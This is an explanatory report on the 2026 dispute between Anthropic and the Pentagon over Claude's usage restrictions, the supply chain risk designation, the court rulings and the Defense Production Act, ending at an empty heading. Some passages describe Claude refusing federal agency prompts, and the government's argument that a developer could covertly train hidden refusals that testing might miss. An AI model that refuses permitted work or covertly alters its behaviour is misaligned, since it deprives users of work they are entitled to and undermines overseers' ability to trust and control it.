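# Government pressure on AI companies and the reliability of checks on developers

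## What checks AI developers, and how a government can weaken those checks

AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the United States, train large AI models and sell access to them. A check is something that can stop a developer or its customer from doing what it would otherwise do. Developers create some checks themselves when they train their models to refuse some requests, write limits on use into their contracts, publish safety policies, and sometimes adopt charters that name a public purpose. Legislatures check developers by passing statutes, and courts do so by deciding disputes about most of the other checks.

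Governments write and enforce some of these checks, but they also buy AI models, and as buyers they are subject to other checks. A defence ministry whose contract forbids certain uses may want the prohibition removed, and it can press the seller in ways that ordinary customers cannot. In the United States, such a dispute reached the courts in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded with a supply chain risk designation, an official finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. It relied on two statutes, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results.

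### The checks and who enforces them

The lawsuit documented how a developer's own limits work in a military deployment. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. The detection software is much weaker in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. It records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything.

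During training, a developer rewards some responses and discourages others, so that the finished model declines certain requests, whoever makes them. Nobody has to enforce these refusals at the moment of use. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. The refusals held against a federal agency, though Anthropic did not want them to in this case. This kind of check depends on what the developer chose to train, and the training does not always work. Anthropic also cannot alter a copy of Claude that already runs on Pentagon systems. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

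A usage restriction is a contract term in which the customer agrees not to use a model for stated purposes. It works only if the customer obeys it or a court enforces it. Judge Lin called Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", because the company cannot enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon uses Claude. Anthropic would have to learn of a breach from the customer, a contractor or the press. Such terms are also negotiable, and by January 2026 the Pentagon's version already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

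In a voluntary safety policy, a developer commits to testing a model before releasing it and to taking precautions if the results are bad. The company's own executives and directors enforce the policy and can rewrite it. Outsiders can enforce it only where a law lets them. For instance, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish such a policy and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if they don't follow it.

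Company structure checks developers indirectly, through the duties of the people in charge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. These arrangements depend on directors taking the purpose seriously. If they do not, enforcement depends on a shareholder or state attorney general who has legal standing to sue and is willing to do so.

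Unlike a voluntary policy, a statute binds a company that disagrees with it. It works only if a legislature has addressed the problem and an official will bring cases. Statutes also restrain governments. Before excluding a supplier under section 3252 of title 10, one of the two statutes behind the designation, the secretary of defence must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

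Courts ultimately enforce contracts, charters and statutes, but they can act only when someone with the right to sue does so. They must then decide how closely to examine an official's reasons. Deference means accepting the executive's judgment, especially on national security, unless it is clearly unsupported. The two courts in the Anthropic dispute applied it very differently. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI supply during a war. In September a divided panel upheld the exclusion, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.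 Judge Lin had accepted in August that she owed the government deference, but found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The rulings do not formally contradict each other because the statutes differ. Still, a company in Anthropic's position would have much more protection if the court required evidence for the decision instead of asking only who had the authority to make it.

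### Five forms of pressure

A government can pressure a developer by setting conditions on what it buys, excluding the developer from contracts, compelling it to supply products or services, punishing it for speech, or overriding the state laws that bind it. Between January and March 2026, the Pentagon used or threatened several of these measures against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the underlying facts as largely undisputed.

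| Form of pressure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | The government buys only from developers that accept its terms | In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services |
| Exclusion from contracts | The government stops buying, or bars others from using the supplier in government work | In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk |
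| Compulsory supply | The government orders a company to provide its product | In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act |
| Punishment for speech | The government imposes a penalty because of what a company said | Judge Lin found that the measures against Anthropic punished its public criticism; the D.C. Circuit panel rejected the retaliation claim before it |
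| Preemption of state law | Federal law displaces a state's rules | In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bar on most state AI regulation, which the Senate then removed |

Some of this is ordinary government business. Any large buyer sets terms, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. An any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the vendor, is one such purchasing condition. Exclusion varies more in severity, and in its mildest form an agency lets a contract lapse. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasted that ordinary route with the Pentagon's choice of a rarely used supply chain statute. Hegseth went further when he publicly announced the designation, telling every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity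 with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

A seller facing exclusion can keep its terms by giving up the sale, but a seller under a valid order to supply may lose control of its terms. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president power to make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Whether the president could use that power to remove usage restrictions from an AI model is a separate legal question.

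Retaliation means government punishment of a person or company for speech that the First Amendment protects. Under the test Judge Lin applied, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The burden then moves to the government, which can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have. The outcome therefore depends largely on motive, which is easier to prove when officials announce their reasons on social media.

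Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides a state statute that conflicts with it, and Congress can displace state rules without replacing them. A developer may welcome preemption, since it is the most likely of the five forms to affect a check that the developer never wanted.

### What pressure can do to a check

Government pressure may change what a company does even if every law remains in force. During the negotiations, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on Pentagon use, though this may only have been bargaining. The effect on bystanders, whom nobody had ordered to keep quiet, is harder to explain as bargaining. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's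 risks.

Government pressure can also remove a legal check altogether. A court can enforce a usage restriction in a contract, but not after the parties have removed it. A later chief executive who regrets the concession would have to get the customer to agree to restore the restriction. Similarly, courts can't enforce a state statute that Congress has preempted.

A check may also remain in place but come under the control of the body it is meant to restrain. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the law still limits the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to interpret it, often for operations that no outsider can see. Something similar happened with the designation of Anthropic. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the assessment while he was negotiating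 the disputed contract. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the task. Judge Lin held that the substitution broke the regulations.

A government can still have good reason to put pressure on a developer. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Invective aside, the argument has force. No voter chose Anthropic's board. The company can revise its usage policy without a hearing or a vote, and citizens who find the policy too strict or too lax cannot remove the people who wrote it. If Congress has left a practice lawful and a private seller forbids it to the whole military, the seller is making public policy, at least where few rivals offer a comparable product. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that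 the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies. But whatever was said at that meeting, having to call a vendor for an exception would be a real difficulty for a commander.

Anthropic replied that it claimed no such authority. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A supplier has little veto power if the customer can replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, though he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". How much power a developer's terms give it over the government therefore depends partly on how many developers can do the same work and whether they all insist on the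 same terms.

### Telling regulation from the undermining of a check

Since some pressure is legitimate, the fact of pressure settles little. Four questions help to separate regulation from the undermining of a check.

1. Does the action have a legal basis? An official needs a statute or a constitutional power that covers the whole of what he did. Section 3252 allows the secretary to keep a supplier out of certain national security systems. Judge Lin found nothing in it that lets him forbid military contractors all dealings with that supplier.

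2. Does it follow a fair process? Ordinarily a company should learn the reasons and have a chance to answer before a decision becomes final, unless there is real urgency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only through its lawsuit, and Judge Lin concluded that the basis included a mistake about the technology which the company could readily have corrected. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that an earlier hearing would not have changed the secretary's decision, according to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, which The Vanguard USA summarised in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

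3. Does it apply generally? A rule for every supplier in the same position is less likely to be a punishment than an order that names one company. An exclusion always falls on somebody in particular, so the thing to examine is whether the government applied a standard that it would apply to others.

4. Can a court review it? Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, notes that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the other statute behind the designation, gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. The value of that right depends on how much deference the judges give. A threat that works may never reach a judge at all, because the company that gives in has no reason to sue.

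These questions are more useful for detecting abuse than for deciding which checks ought to exist. Hegseth's January memorandum does fairly well on them, because a buyer may set its terms and he set the same ones for every AI contract. Yet it would remove usage restrictions from all the Pentagon's AI contracts at once, which excluding a single company does not do. An action can also fail one of the questions and still serve a sound purpose, as when an official with good grounds for excluding a supplier skips the hearing. A court can send that decision back for a proper process. Only a legislature can settle, for every supplier and for the Pentagon, whether the military should be able to buy AI without any private limits on its use.

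## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use and Anthropic's refusal

For about two years the Pentagon used Claude under the two restrictions that it later refused to accept. American defence and intelligence agencies began working with the model in 2024, and Claude Gov followed in March 2025. While the restrictions were in force, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets companies for classified work, examined Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody at the Pentagon identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk before 2 March 2026.

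The government's use of Claude grew quickly in the summer of 2025. In June the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August the GSA arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government. The price was $1 per agency for a year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, and by December the Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff.

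By early 2026 Claude was also the only AI model on the military's classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, as calling this reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute, because a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals. A sole supplier's contract terms also matter far more than those of one supplier among five, and the Pentagon had made itself dependent on Anthropic before it objected to the company's terms.

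### Negotiations over GenAI.mil

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the D.C. Circuit, says the Pentagon changed its position that September. Pentagon negotiators insisted for the first time that Claude be available "for all lawful uses". They wanted the same freedom for the department's contractors and subcontractors, with no usage restrictions left in the agreement.

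Anthropic had never supplied a model without a usage policy, but it agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, keeping only those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael about those two restrictions between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026.

Michael and Amodei had been corresponding for about a month when Hegseth issued his AI strategy for the department on 9 January. In a section subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" be written into every AI contract. This must have made Michael's job harder, because any exception for Anthropic would now depart from a written order by the secretary. Amodei still sent Michael a detailed proposal on 15 January. He wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's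 knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts its operations.

Michael and Judge Lin also interpreted the same proposal in opposite ways. Michael said that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had raised the idea of real-time calls for exceptions, and he cited this as evidence that the company wanted an approval role in military operations. Judge Lin treated the idea as an offer to relax the restrictions when necessary. Both readings are possible, because exceptions would have loosened the restrictions, but Anthropic, a private company, would have decided whether to grant them.

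Meanwhile, the disagreement became public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity in their emails.

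### Anthropic's reasons for the two restrictions

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly because of reliability. Large language models make mistakes that their developers can't fully predict, and the risk increases when a model acts on its own, because nobody reviews each step before the next one. People can usually correct a model's mistakes in office work later, but a mistake in a weapon may kill civilians or American troops. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for this use.

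The technical objection to mass surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The legal objection was that lawmakers wrote existing law without anticipating what AI can do with very large amounts of personal information. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of separate records, too many for its staff to read and combine into a profile of each person, but a model could do that cheaply. If the law restricts how an agency obtains records but barely restricts how it combines them, a promise to follow the law does little to limit surveillance.

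Neither argument supports a permanent ban, because models could become more reliable and Congress could update surveillance law. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei referred to what "today's technology" can safely and reliably do. But he also wrote that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values, and an Anthropic executive told the court that giving up the limits would contradict the company's founding purpose. The Pentagon therefore had some grounds for doubting that Anthropic's refusal was only an engineering judgment, and a company with a moral objection may keep it after the technical problem is solved.

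The restrictions were also much narrower than the public quarrel suggested. Anthropic accepted military use of its models in general, including help with targeting. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, the Polish broadcaster TVN24's account of BBC reporting, describes the use of Claude on the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir runs and the Pentagon uses to sort intelligence. Analysts reviewed satellite images and drone footage on the platform, then used Claude and other language models to help identify possible targets.

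In June 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International had described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have breached the company's restrictions. This is probably a correct reading of the terms. The restriction on autonomous warfare covers weapons that act without a human decision, but not a model that suggests a target to an officer who then orders the strike. It would not have protected the people in the school from an officer's bad decision made with Claude's advice.

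### What restrained Claude Gov in practice

Amodei's ignorance about Minab results from how Anthropic supplied the model. Anthropic delivered Claude Gov to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that holds a contract directly with the department. The companies whose platforms carried the model agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, including an addendum for government customers. From then on, the restrictions were contractual promises between organisations, and Anthropic could neither see the prompts nor shut the model down. If a military unit had used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic might have had a good claim for breach of contract without ever learning that it had one.

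Anthropic's staff appear to have asked about a particular military operation on only one recorded occasion, which fits this pattern. An executive, whom Michael did not name, commented on Claude's use in the operation to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The question went to another contractor because Anthropic could not see the operation itself.

Anthropic could influence a model before it entered service because it decided how to train it. It had used that influence partly to make Claude Gov more cooperative than the commercial versions, which may refuse to handle classified material. But a developer can also use training to add refusals. Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models therefore addresses the fear that it might switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, but not the fear that it might deliver a model already trained to refuse certain orders.

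The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new version, which gave partial protection against such a model. They used prompts that imitated real work and compared the answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests would probably catch a model that refused a common task, but a refusal that appeared only in rare circumstances would be harder to find, since no tester can try every prompt. The government's lawyers argued this in court, writing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. Their case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

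### From the ultimatum to the designations

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called their concerns "understandable" and said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. He then told them that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

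The Pentagon called its proposal a "best and final offer", according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Amodei publicly refused it on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not accept "in good conscience".

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Hegseth made his announcement shortly after the deadline passed. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and called the decision final. The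 next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the American military used Claude in the war.

Pentagon officials completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, two other senior officials recommended the designation based on it, and Hegseth signed on 3 March. Anthropic received two formal notices the next day. One relied on section 3252 and excluded the company from procurements for national security systems. The other relied on section 4713 of title 41, the procurement statute at issue in the D.C. Circuit, and applied every exclusion the statute allows to all of Anthropic's covered products. Together, the notices kept Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain as either a contractor or a subcontractor.

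Michael wrote in his memorandum that the Pentagon had at first faced a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". He said the risk then grew because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Yet on the morning of 4 March, after the designations had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

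No agreement followed. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that the designation was in effect, as reported in Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). According to Scientific American, Michael declared on X that the talks were dead while Amodei was still trying to revive them.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" concerned who should decide how the military uses AI. Defence officials also made the practical argument that once the military has bought a tool, it must be free to use it in every lawful way without negotiating operational limits with the seller. Officers plan operations around their equipment, so they need to know beforehand what they may do with it. The two restrictions may look clear in a contract and still be hard to apply. For instance, a search of foreign communications can bring in many messages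 from Americans, and at some point a lawyer would have to decide whether it had become mass surveillance. If the contract does not settle this, the Pentagon must either decide alone, which makes the restriction depend on its good faith, or ask the vendor and wait for an answer.

Anthropic's reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's warning that a product is unsuitable for some purpose. Military buyers take such warnings seriously, but a commander in an emergency may decide to ignore one and accept the danger. A contractual prohibition removes that choice, even when not using the product would be worse. Defence against incoming missiles is the hardest case for Anthropic, because a person may not have time to approve each shot. Requiring human approval could then lead to deaths, including of civilians. Anthropic could answer, and may well be right, that an unreliable model makes a poor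 missile defence, but the Pentagon has a strong claim to be the one that weighs the two dangers.

The Pentagon feared a vendor's veto partly because the model itself might refuse requests. Its lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusal in 2025 of prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The incident supports their case in one respect, because it showed that a model may not work when needed even if its supplier means well. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, so the incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov. Judges disagreed about how much weight to give such refusals. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted in September that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

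Michael's complaint about the overseas operation is harder to assess. He said that the Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in it, and a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that raises objections during a war. Judge Lin found nothing to show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or about Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

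Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon without denying that Anthropic may criticise the government or decline its business. He is concerned about the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over some lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, but excluding the company from the whole supply chain needs a further argument. The best argument is that Claude had spread into other companies' products, so cancelling only the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would have left the model in systems bought from other contractors. Anthropic replied that ordinary procurement rules already allow officials to change subcontractors or end contracts. Using those rules across many contracts would have been slower, but it would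 not have branded the company a threat to national security.

The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Officials said such uses were already prohibited, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. If both claims are true, Anthropic was risking its government business over restrictions that would not have blocked anything the Pentagon planned to do.

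But intentions can change with a new secretary or a new war, and the Pentagon can rewrite its internal policies without asking Congress. A contract would have kept the limits in place until both parties agreed to remove them. Anthropic wanted a written restriction for that reason, while the Pentagon objected to needing a company's consent to do something the law allowed. Each side could say that the other had little to lose by giving way, but neither would leave the final decision to the other.

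### Removal and its costs

Civilian agencies acted first. On the day of Trump's post, the GSA suspended Claude on the platform where agencies test AI models, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury, the State Department and others followed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

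The main order covering the military was a memorandum from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Judge Lin dates it to 5 March and CBS News to 6 March. Davies gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only she could grant an exemption. Applicants had to show that the work was mission-critical, directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative. They also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

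Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon, and Davies ordered officials to write the ban into current and future contracts. Her instructions were narrower than Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, but trade associations complained that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. A software supplier might be able to stop using Claude quickly but need months to find out which parts of its code Claude had written. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* advised contractors that the government could continue to enforce the ban in their federal work.

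Anthropic told the California court that it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon if the full set of measures remained in force. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about their relationship with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, had already switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

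The larger figures were forecasts Anthropic made while seeking relief from a court, and they assumed a ban that never took full effect. They are therefore better evidence of what the full measures might have done than of what Anthropic lost. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the government-wide order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation. The designation under section 4713 stayed in force, so Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon work but could keep many of its other customers.

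### Mythos and the end of military use

Within weeks of the designations, other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems against attack. It had already briefed senior officials, and it later gave government partners access to the model. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April for talks the company described as productive. News outlets reported around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services in the days after Trump's order, and the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon.

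This cooperation weakens the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with, and Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain it. One possible explanation is that an agency may use a capable model to look for flaws in software, where people can check what it finds, and still not trust the same supplier inside a weapons system. But neither Trump's order nor Davies's memorandum made that distinction. Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Davies had described them as an unacceptable risk on all of the Pentagon's systems.

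Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In March Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected it to take over a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Hegseth's six-month deadline passed at the end of August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier. He said that users there liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. These judgments come from an official with an interest in the change, though they are consistent with his view that the Pentagon should never have depended on one model.

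MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in early October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering. One said staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. The Pentagon missed its own deadline by about a month and gave no reason. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are hard to remove once an organisation has built them into its work. Trump had met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the announcement.

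## The threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act

On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. Three days later, the Pentagon moved to exclude the company instead. Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the Act would have allowed one.

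Accounts of what the Pentagon would have ordered also differ. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting who said officials had threatened to use the software even if Anthropic did not agree, which could mean only removing the restrictions from the contract. A senior defence official quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) instead described forcing Anthropic to adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs. The law may treat these demands very differently, since the first would only release the Pentagon from its promises, while the second would require Anthropic's engineers to build something.

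### How the Act works

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the president could direct industry towards military production. Its main powers to compel companies are in Title I. Under the priorities power, the government can place a "rated" order, which a company must fill before its other customers' orders. The company must also accept the order if the president finds it capable of doing the work. Under the allocation power, the president can decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Officials used this power in the Korean War to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian production, and again in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. It has otherwise been used little, according to research by the former military appeals judge James Baker, cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein,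 2026).

The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Officials could order Anthropic to deliver a model, but they would therefore have struggled to justify seizing the company's computers or the files that contain the model.

The Title I powers belong to the president, who has delegated them to cabinet secretaries. Under Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, the secretary of commerce controls priorities and allocations for most industrial goods and services. The Commerce Department lets the Pentagon place rated orders. Hegseth could probably have sent Anthropic a rated order himself, but he would have needed the commerce secretary or a new delegation from the president to use the allocation power on an AI model.

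The president may also first have to make a formal finding that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get what it needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, describes this condition in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). But the statute applies this condition to controls on the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so an order to one company for one service might not require the finding.

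A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to Anthropic, though the prospect of prison might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defies one risks much larger penalties for contempt. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days.

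Under the Commerce Department's regulation, a supplier may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". In both cases, the department can direct otherwise.

Most of the Act is temporary, including the priorities and allocation powers. These powers lapsed in October and November 2025, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing GenAI.mil. Congress then renewed them twice, the second time until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They were therefore in force when Hegseth made his threat.

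Congress has since extended them again, but only briefly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December. President Trump signed the resulting stopgap law in early September, and *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (The Trucker, 2026) lists defence production among the authorities it extended. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill. The Act was still in force that day but was due to expire in eight days.

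### Ordering the existing product

The Pentagon would have had a strong legal case for ordering Claude Gov on the terms it had already accepted. Agencies regularly use priority orders to buy software and computing services. Anthropic also could not easily have argued that the Act does not cover AI. In 2023 the Biden administration used a different part of the Act, its information-gathering power, to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. A duty to report is far milder than a duty to supply, but that use supports the view that AI companies fall within the Act.

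An order of this kind would have given the Pentagon little in February 2026. Anthropic was already supplying the model, and the Pentagon was not waiting behind other customers. The order would have become useful if Anthropic had withdrawn Claude before the Pentagon had a replacement, but Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon objected to the restrictions, which an order on the existing terms would have left in place.

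### Ordering the same product on different terms

Suppose the Pentagon had instead ordered the same model without the two restrictions. Government lawyers could argue that the product had not changed, because the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, would be identical and only the contract would be different. They could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that an unrestricted Claude would be a new product because the company had never supplied a model without a usage policy.

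The Commerce Department's regulation gives Anthropic a possible defence under either description. If an unrestricted Claude is a new product, Anthropic can say it does not supply that product. If only the terms differ, Anthropic can say the Pentagon refuses to meet its established terms of sale. The second defence is weaker because Anthropic had rewritten its usage policy for the Pentagon and had offered to drop most of what remained. The Commerce Department could remove both defences by directing Anthropic to accept the order, and a court would then have to decide what the Act itself allows.

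Congress did not state in the Act whether the government may rewrite a seller's terms. The president can make a company accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests lawmakers wanted to move defence orders up the queue, not let officials draft the contract. The wording of the allocation power has no such limit. Rozenshtein thought this breadth arguably favours the government, though he quoted the legal analyst Charlie Bullock as saying neither side had "a slam dunk".

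The government has the better argument from the text alone, but the history helps Anthropic. Officials allocated copper because metal that went into consumer goods could not also go into shells. Removing a restriction from a software contract does not free supplies for the military, so it is hard to describe as allocating a scarce resource. Judges might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that Congress clearly authorised compulsion in this Act, and the dispute would then return to how far that compulsion extends.

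### Ordering Anthropic to retrain the model

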